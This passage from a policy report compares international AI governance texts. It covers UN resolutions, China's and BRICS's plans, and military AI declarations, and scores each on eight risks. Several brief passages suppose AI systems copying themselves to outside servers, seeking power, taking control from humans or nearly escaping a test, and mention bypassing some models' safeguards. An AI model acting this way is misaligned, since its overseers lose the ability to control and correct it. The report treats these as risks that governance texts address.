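| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons and loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop such weapons, ways to verify promises, and common tests |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did, and more open-source AI |

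Amodei's proposed ban would overlap with the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspectors, so his second request, for verification, might add more than the ban would.

The executives asked governments to set limits that their companies could partly adopt on their own. Altman told the council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Bengio rejected the idea that competition left them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. His argument is strongest if the companies slow down together, because a single company that stopped might lose its lead to a less careful rival. That risk is also a good reason for common standards.

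Delangue was the least comfortable with the meeting's tone, warning that science-fiction imagery could spread fear and should not drive decisions. He proposed more open-source AI, which would distribute control more widely, but the scientific panel had pointed out that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

Governments disagreed about what to do next. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that worries about control of AI were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, but it left regulation to each state and created no new body. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended every country's right to choose its own technology, warned against rival blocs and "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models. Ed Miliband,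 the British foreign secretary, said the companies' warnings were right and that Britain wanted a single set of global standards.

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them, and on this evidence a binding decision on frontier AI is unlikely soon. The executives' requests made more progress outside the UN. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, which included common evaluation and incident sharing.

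### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. If a model nearly escaped a test in one country, developers elsewhere could check their own test systems for the same flaw.

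The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. The dangers he cited included AI in warfare and falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Assembly's limit to civilian AI does not apply to the Secretary-General's speeches.

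The response in Bridgetown addressed both safety and access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and funders to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

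EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres said countries differ in their ability to deal with AI's dangers, and that everyone exposed to the technology deserves a say in decisions about it.

Company leaders disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Some with ties to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are in favour, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to keep going at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, Donald Trump brought executives together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, far from the independent oversight Guterres wants.

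A Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot make governments negotiate one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. The most obvious place for governments to begin is the consultations for the 2027 dialogue, where they could agree that frontier risks are a priority. Independent oversight would need a further decision, and the United States has already opposed new global structures.

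### Which parts of the UN changed their emphasis

The General Assembly's adopted texts have not moved towards covering loss of control. The 2025 resolution describes fewer dangers than the one from March 2024, partly because it was meant to set up two bodies. The Geneva Dialogue dealt largely with development, digital divides and rights.

The scientific panel shifted toward treating loss of control as a serious danger, though it discusses inequality and present harms at much greater length. The Security Council meeting went furthest in this direction, partly because the council deals with threats to peace and was always likely to hear more about weapons and runaway systems than about connecting schools. The strongest warnings came from invited speakers, and the council's members did not agree on a response.

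Guterres and the participants in Bridgetown kept their older concerns when they added frontier risks. So attention to loss of control has grown in the UN's scientific advice and speeches, with little sign so far that it has displaced attention to development. The common understandings due in 2027 will be a better test, because governments will have to choose priorities and write them down.

### Scores on the eight risks

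| Risk | March 2024 resolution | Global Digital Compact | 2025 resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental harm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
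| Military use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *How governments adopted it* | *Without a vote* | *As part of the Pact for the Future* | *Without a vote* |

The March 2024 resolution's score of 1 for environmental harm is generous, because its preamble says only that bad uses of AI could undermine the environmental side of sustainable development. The preamble also mentions "malicious actors" but doesn't say what they might do, so the mention doesn't count toward the resolution's scores for cyber or CBRN misuse.

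The compact gets a 1 for the environment because governments want to limit the damage from digital technology but set out no specific step for AI. The 2025 resolution gets its only point for listing the protection of human rights as a topic for the dialogue, and a stricter scorer would give it 0.

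## China's action plan and the BRICS statement

Since 2023, Chinese texts on AI have treated exclusion from the technology as one of its main dangers, a concern China's ambassador repeated when he warned the Security Council about "digital hegemony". In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar view. The Chinese and BRICS texts also cover bias, misuse and environmental harm, but none of them clearly describes loss of control.

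### The 2023 initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The text, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is one government's proposal rather than an agreement.

Sovereignty appears early in China's text. China wants companies that supply AI abroad to obey local laws, and it opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A fake recording of a candidate, made abroad, would clearly count. A foreign chatbot's accurate answers about a protest might also count, because the text doesn't distinguish interference from unwelcome information.

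China also wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies, "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials generally use for sanctions and export controls.

The initiative names terrorists, extremists and organised criminals as groups that might misuse AI, but doesn't specify how. Although it doesn't mention biological weapons, China circulated it at the UN under several agenda items, including the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

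Its strongest line on control is that developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also calls for developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and for governments to set up testing based on risk levels.

### From the initiative to the action plan

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. Like the American-led resolution of March 2024, it covers only civilian AI. It is mainly about sharing technology, training and infrastructure, with little on specific dangers.

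A year later, on 26 July 2025, a conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). More than 1,500 people from 73 countries and regions attended, according to Fudan University. The plan lists no signatories, so it is unclear how many governments other than China's agreed to it.

| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
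| Sovereignty | Obey local laws; do not use AI to interfere in other countries | Respect for sovereignty, as a general principle |
| Unequal access | Equal rights to AI; no monopolies or exclusive groups | Joint laboratories, training, infrastructure and shared data for developing countries |
| Discrimination | Avoid bias in data, design and use | More varied training data; technical standards that help remove bias |
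| Misuse | By terrorists, extremists and organised criminals | In general, with ways to trace AI services |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability", as a general principle |
| Disinformation | China opposes it | Nothing |
| Environmental harm | Nothing; AI can help with climate change | Energy and water efficiency standards; low-power chips |
| Military use | Major countries should be prudent | Nothing |

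The action plan is more practical than the initiative, but it describes fewer dangers. Its first six points are about developing and spreading AI. The tenth of its 13 points covers safety and calls on countries to assess risks promptly, manage systems in tiers according to risk, build a testing system, and share information about threats and emergency responses. A government could use these steps for a model that copies itself to outside servers or for a faulty medical program, but the plan mentions neither.

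China's government published a follow-up plan in July 2026. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, and is meant to help close the "intelligence divide" between countries, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### What "controllability" means

The action plan doesn't define "controllability", which could mean that engineers can stop a model or that a government can supervise the output people get from it.

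China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee first published in September 2024, suggests that officials worry about both. It covers AI-generated content that could threaten national and ideological security. It also warns that future systems might copy themselves, acquire outside resources, seek power and try to take control from humans. This warning is much closer to Western descriptions of loss of control than anything in the action plan, so the plan's gap probably doesn't mean that officials were unaware of the danger.

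### The BRICS statement

The BRICS leaders adopted their statement on AI governance at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 and endorsed it in the summit's main declaration (BRICS, 2025). The statement is a set of voluntary guidelines for civilian AI, which countries can apply through their own laws or through international frameworks.

The BRICS statement begins with sovereignty and access, saying that every country has the right to regulate AI within its borders and to develop the technology itself. The leaders want easier access to "critical components", which presumably include advanced chips, and they don't want technical standards to keep out poorer countries and small firms.

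The statement is more specific than the Chinese texts about several present harms:

- **Disinformation.** Realistic fakes could manipulate public opinion, stir up unrest and weaken trust in institutions. The leaders propose tools to flag false content quickly, media education, and ethical guidelines and regulations. They don't mention elections.
- **Discrimination.** They want independent audits and tools to find and reduce bias, and they name women, minorities and people with disabilities among those whom biased systems tend to affect most.
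- **Jobs.** AI could displace workers, make work more intense and threaten workers' dignity. The leaders say it is "imperative" to protect workers but not how.
- **Environmental harm.** Developers should minimise emissions, energy and water use, and electronic waste.
- **Cyber misuse.** Developers should design AI systems so that people can detect and prevent fraud, computer attacks and other cybercrime.

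The leaders also raise some concerns that rarely appear in other international texts. They worry that relying too much on AI could weaken people's thinking and decision-making. They object to "exploitative data extraction" and want fair payment when AI uses copyrighted work. For example, a foreign company might train a model on a Brazilian musician's recordings without asking or paying her.

The BRICS leaders want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and they say countries should address "both immediate and long-term risks". But they don't describe an AI system that escapes oversight.

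They do discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They warn that a few actors might own it, which could worsen inequality and make other countries dependent on those owners. This is a long-term risk, but it does not require the AI to malfunction, since an AGI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still cause these harms. A text can therefore address long-term risks without covering loss of control.

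BRICS ministers reaffirmed their support for the statement in May 2026, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. On 12 September, the leaders adopted a broader declaration in New Delhi, separate from the New Delhi Declaration from February's AI summit. In it, they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*).

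### Scores on the eight risks

| Risk | Action plan | BRICS statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 0 | 2 |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 2 | 2 |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 0 | 2 |
| Environmental harm | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 2 |
| CBRN misuse | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 |
| *Who agreed to it* | *No list of signatories* | *Leaders of the BRICS countries* |

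Mentioning "controllability" or human oversight does not describe a danger, so both texts score 0 for loss of control, as the Global Digital Compact did. A generous scorer could give each a 1.

Two of the BRICS statement's scores of 2 are close calls. It gets a 2 for jobs and economic power because it supports market rules that encourage competition, though it has no definite measure for displaced workers. It gets a 2 for cyber misuse because it asks for systems designed to make misuse detectable, though it leaves the method to developers.

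### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference that published the action plan. Nobody signed an agreement to create the organisation until a year later, although some coverage, such as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, treated it as already launched.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Twelve were Asian and ten were African, and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia were among the countries that signed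 at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members but was still being set up, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). With one ratification, the agreement was at about the same stage as the Council of Europe's treaty.

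Unlike the other Chinese and BRICS texts, the agreement is a treaty, but its main effect is to create an organisation. The members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The organisation's main functions are aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. The summary does not list inspecting developers or restricting dangerous models.

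The new body is in tension with the BRICS statement, in which the leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and said that countries must avoid fragmenting and duplicating it "at all costs". A year later, China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia helped found an organisation that Caixin Global (2026) describes as outside the UN system. Supporters can point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

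### State control or fair access?

Critics think these texts put development and state power ahead of safety and rights. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 contributed to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He argues that China's idea of sovereignty amounts in practice to "deference to state control of information". He expects the new organisation to make that approach seem normal, partly by training officials and setting standards.

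The Chinese texts give Caster some support. The initiative's rule against disturbing other countries' "social order" protects governments. Unlike the Council of Europe treaty, neither the initiative nor the action plan sets out a way for people to challenge their own government's use of AI.

His criticism fits the BRICS statement less well. The statement calls for independent audits of bias, and it scores higher on disinformation and discrimination than any of the governments' summit texts from Bletchley to New Delhi. But if "safety" means preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control, the critics are right about both the action plan and the BRICS statement.

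Supporters reply that exclusion from AI is a serious risk too. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the Rio summit that AI must not become "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's view that the world must choose between open, inclusive development led by China and an American approach based on export controls and small blocs.

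That choice is too stark, but depending on foreign models is a real danger. If a country's hospitals relied on one to read scans, a change in the supplier's export rules could cut them off overnight. The American order of June 2026 showed that this can happen to users of the most advanced models.

Western governments also address unequal access. The United States led a UN resolution on digital divides, and France made access a main theme of its 2025 summit. The Chinese texts add the claim that governments cause some of the exclusion themselves, through export controls and closed groups. The eight-risk scale has no separate entry for exclusion, so it barely counts the danger these texts emphasise most.

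China also benefits from this argument. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, describes a strategy to make Chinese open-weight models the global default, especially in developing countries, where cost matters more than a small lead in performance. China's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why the action plan promotes open-source AI without mentioning that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The plan asks only for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

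Access and safety could still support each other. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, cites studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass than those of comparable Western ones. She thinks the new organisation could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing as these models spread. The action plan already proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, which would be a practical first step.

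## Agreements on military AI

None of the agreements on civilian AI covers military use. The Council of Europe convention leaves out national defence, the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the UN General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI also exclude military uses. Governments have therefore dealt with military AI separately, through a declaration led by the United States, three summit documents, a short American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, and long-running talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, but none of these has yet produced a treaty.

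Armies using AI must obey international humanitarian law, the law of war. It requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. Much of the disagreement is about whether military AI needs new rules or only better ways of applying the existing ones.

### The US-led political declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, 32 states had endorsed it. Two American defence officials, Steene and Jenks (2023), published the text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene had helped to develop the declaration, so the commentary is a better guide to what the drafters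 meant than to how well the declaration works.

The declaration covers every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll, and consists of ten measures that states "should" take. For a system that recommends targets, the main ones would work roughly like this:

1. The military defines what the system is for, such as spotting armoured vehicles in satellite images.
2. Senior officials oversee its development and deployment, because mistakes could be serious.
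3. Lawyers review whether the planned use is legal.
4. Testers check the system for its defined use, and keep checking throughout its life.
5. Operators learn its limits, so that they don't simply approve whatever it recommends. This tendency to trust a machine too much is called automation bias.
6. The military keeps a way to disengage or deactivate the system if it behaves in ways nobody intended.

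The declaration is not legally binding, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a state was following it. A system's data and design should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend to allow audits by anyone else. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each state decides what is appropriate.

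Fifty-four states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, when they met in the United States and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). DefenseScoop (2024) put the number at close to 60 that October. The process stopped after the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

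### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a voluntary text.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 on a later list | No | No |

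The first figure, for The Hague, comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, which notes that Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not to join. Other sources give slightly different counts.

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) listed concerns about unreliable systems, unclear liability, the role of humans and unintended escalation. The signatories also said that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it before enough testing. They promised to work to keep humans responsible for decisions, but otherwise mostly invited states to study the subject and write national strategies. Critics quoted in the South China Morning Post article *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* objected that the text did not address AI-guided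 drones.

The Seoul text, REAIM (2024), was more specific. It named AI-enabled weapons, systems that advise commanders, cyber operations and information operations as uses that might deserve particular attention. It warned of an arms race and of AI making it easier to start a war. It also stressed the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, the nuclear wording was the main reason China refused to sign.

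At A Coruña the organisers tried to turn principles into practice. The REAIM (2026) text recommends risk assessments before deployment, a training period for operators, audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command. Systems that advise commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the right amount of human involvement depends partly on how well trained and how tired the people are. However, the recommendations are softly worded, with states encouraged to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command.

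The A Coruña Declaration is the most practical of the three texts but has the fewest supporters. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states attending signed it on the day. An undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names 45 states, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan.

In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, objecting that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with control over American forces. A Pentagon strategy in January 2026 permitted "any lawful use" of AI, Just Security reports. China sent a delegation to A Coruña and spoke in favour of prudence and "human-centered" military AI but did not sign the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military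 AI Responsibility Declaration*.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, argues that REAIM can survive without the superpowers because middle powers founded it, though the third summit, in A Coruña, ended without any announcement of a fourth. The argument is plausible for some of REAIM's recommendations, since South Korea, for example, can train its own operators properly whatever the United States does. But the A Coruña text also proposes crisis communication to prevent accidental escalation, and the rivals who most need such a channel did not sign it.

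### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting also included this point.

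China had rejected the Seoul text only two months earlier, mainly because of its nuclear clause. It may have accepted the Lima statement partly because that statement is narrower. The Seoul clause covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the launch would meet the Lima statement's requirement because a human made the decision. The Seoul clause would also require human involvement in the warning that informed it.

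The Lima statement includes no way to check either country's systems. Its main value is that two rivals publicly accepted the same limit, so each can cite the statement if the other appears to abandon that limit.

Governments have since been reluctant to go further. In 2025 a UN resolution introduced by Mexico called for urgent attention to AI in nuclear command systems, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, although an expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear powers do not want conditions on their arsenals. This explains why there is no binding agreement, but it explains less well why the text lacks even a voluntary clause, since the United States had accepted one in Seoul.

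### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. One example is a drone that circles an area, searches for enemy radar and dives on what it finds. States have discussed such weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The treaty uses separate protocols to restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

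From 2024 an expert group worked on what SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes as a "rolling text" prepared by its chair. The draft followed a two-part approach:

- **Ban** weapons that nobody can use in line with humanitarian law, such as a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer.
- **Regulate** the rest, for instance by limiting their targets, how long they operate and over what area, and by requiring human judgement and control. A warship's automatic defence against missiles could remain legal under such limits.

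A ban on weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters would add little, because existing law already prohibits them. Regulations on how weapons are used matter more, because humanitarian law requires commanders to take precautions but doesn't specify whether a drone may search a town for ten minutes or ten hours. The United States has long opposed a binding agreement and preferred guidance on how to apply existing law. That position is reasonable if armies already interpret the law in similar ways, but a shared limit would be more useful if they don't.

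The convention's parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the final days of a conference in November 2026.

| When | Proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
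| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first proposal. Russia reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which summarized the two-part approach. The experts now have two years to develop a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but the parties have not settled what it will contain or whether it will be binding.

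The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, whereas the decision allows two years and leaves binding rules possible. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, which slightly overstates the American result. Either country can still veto binding rules at the end of the two years.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could instead take it to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. They could also look to the precedent of anti-personnel mines. After the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to ban these mines, a group of states agreed on their own ban outside the UN in 1997. Most of the world joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise set clear rules without binding the armies most likely to use the weapons.

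### Near-term and long-term military risks

The military texts deal with five main dangers, and the first three in the table are already present.

| Risk | Example | Most specific response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlawful targeting | A drone attacks soldiers who are surrendering | Legal reviews; the proposed rules in Geneva |
| Errors | A system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier | Testing for a defined use |
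| Reliance on machine advice | An analyst stops checking a system that is usually right | Training against automation bias |
| Escalation | Two navies' automated defences each read the other's reaction as an attack | Crisis communication |
| Loss of control over forces | A drone swarm keeps attacking after its commander recalls it | A way to deactivate the system |

Escalation is partly a near-term risk, since a false alarm from today's software could start a crisis, but the danger would grow if armies let more capable systems respond faster than commanders can follow. Loss of control is more clearly a long-term risk. The A Coruña text names it and is the only one of these texts to mention artificial general intelligence, warning that fast advances could outpace the methods for testing military systems.

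Several safeguards address both malfunction and loss of control. For example, an off switch, if it still worked, would stop a drone with faulty software or one pursuing an aim nobody gave it.

### The dispute over strikes in Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows why reliance on machine advice is hard to regulate. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

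Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

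These accounts could all be true, because software can work as designed on old data and a human can approve its recommendation without noticing the problem. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, so this doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But at that pace, "a human decided" is a weak assurance without evidence of how long that person had and what they saw.

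Rules on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to this case, because people approved the strikes. The American declaration's measures on training and testing are more relevant. The audit trails recommended in the A Coruña text could help establish what happened, but the United States did not endorse that text, and its own declaration lets only defence personnel see the records.

### Scores on the eight risks

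All six texts score 0 on election interference, job loss and economic power, and environmental harm.

| Text | Discrimination and other rights harms | Cyber misuse | CBRN misuse | Misalignment and loss of control | Military use | *Support* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political declaration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | *Close to 60 states* |
| The Hague | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | *57 states* |
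| Seoul | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | *61 states* |
| A Coruña | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *45 states* |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | *2 states* |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | *Consensus in a treaty with 128 parties* |

The political declaration does not use the phrase "loss of control", but it gets a 2 because it says states should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The A Coruña text scores lower because it mentions the danger but includes no specific step against it. A more generous scorer could give it a 2, since its section on risk assessments mentions "emergent behaviours".

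The nuclear statement's score of 2 is also a close call. Requiring human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is a definite rule, but the two leaders only affirmed the need for it. Geneva scores 1 because the parties agreed to work on autonomous weapons without agreeing on any limit.

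## Coverage compared across the instruments

Only the military agreements cover military use. Coverage of the other seven risks is also uneven, which is easier to see with all the scores in one place.

### The scores side by side

"Rights" here means discrimination and other rights harms, "Jobs" includes concentrated economic power, and "Control" means misalignment and loss of control.

| Text | Elections | Rights | Jobs | Environment | Cyber | CBRN | Control | Military | Force | Who joined |
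| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Voluntary | 29 countries, EU |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | 10 countries, EU |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Voluntary | 27 countries, EU |
| Seoul company commitments | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | 20 companies |
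| Paris statement, 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | 90 countries, EU, a UN agency |
| New Delhi company commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | At least 11 companies |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Voluntary | 9 governments, 9 companies |
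| Council of Europe convention | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Treaty, not in force | 21 signatures, 1 ratification |
| Munich accord | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary, expired | 27 companies |
| EU laws on elections | 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Binding | Apply across the EU |
| Hiroshima code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Voluntary | G7; no fixed list of companies |
| EU code | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Voluntary, backed by law | 21 companies, plus xAI in part |
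| UN resolution, March 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | Adopted without a vote |
| Global Digital Compact | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | Adopted by UN members |
| UN resolution, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | Adopted without a vote |
| China's action plan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | No list |
| BRICS statement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Voluntary | BRICS leaders |
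| US-led military declaration | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Voluntary | Close to 60 states |
| REAIM, The Hague | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Voluntary | 57 states |
| REAIM, Seoul | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Voluntary | 61 states |
| REAIM, A Coruña | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Voluntary | 45 states |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Voluntary | 2 states |
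| Geneva decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Agreement to keep working | Consensus of a 128-party treaty |

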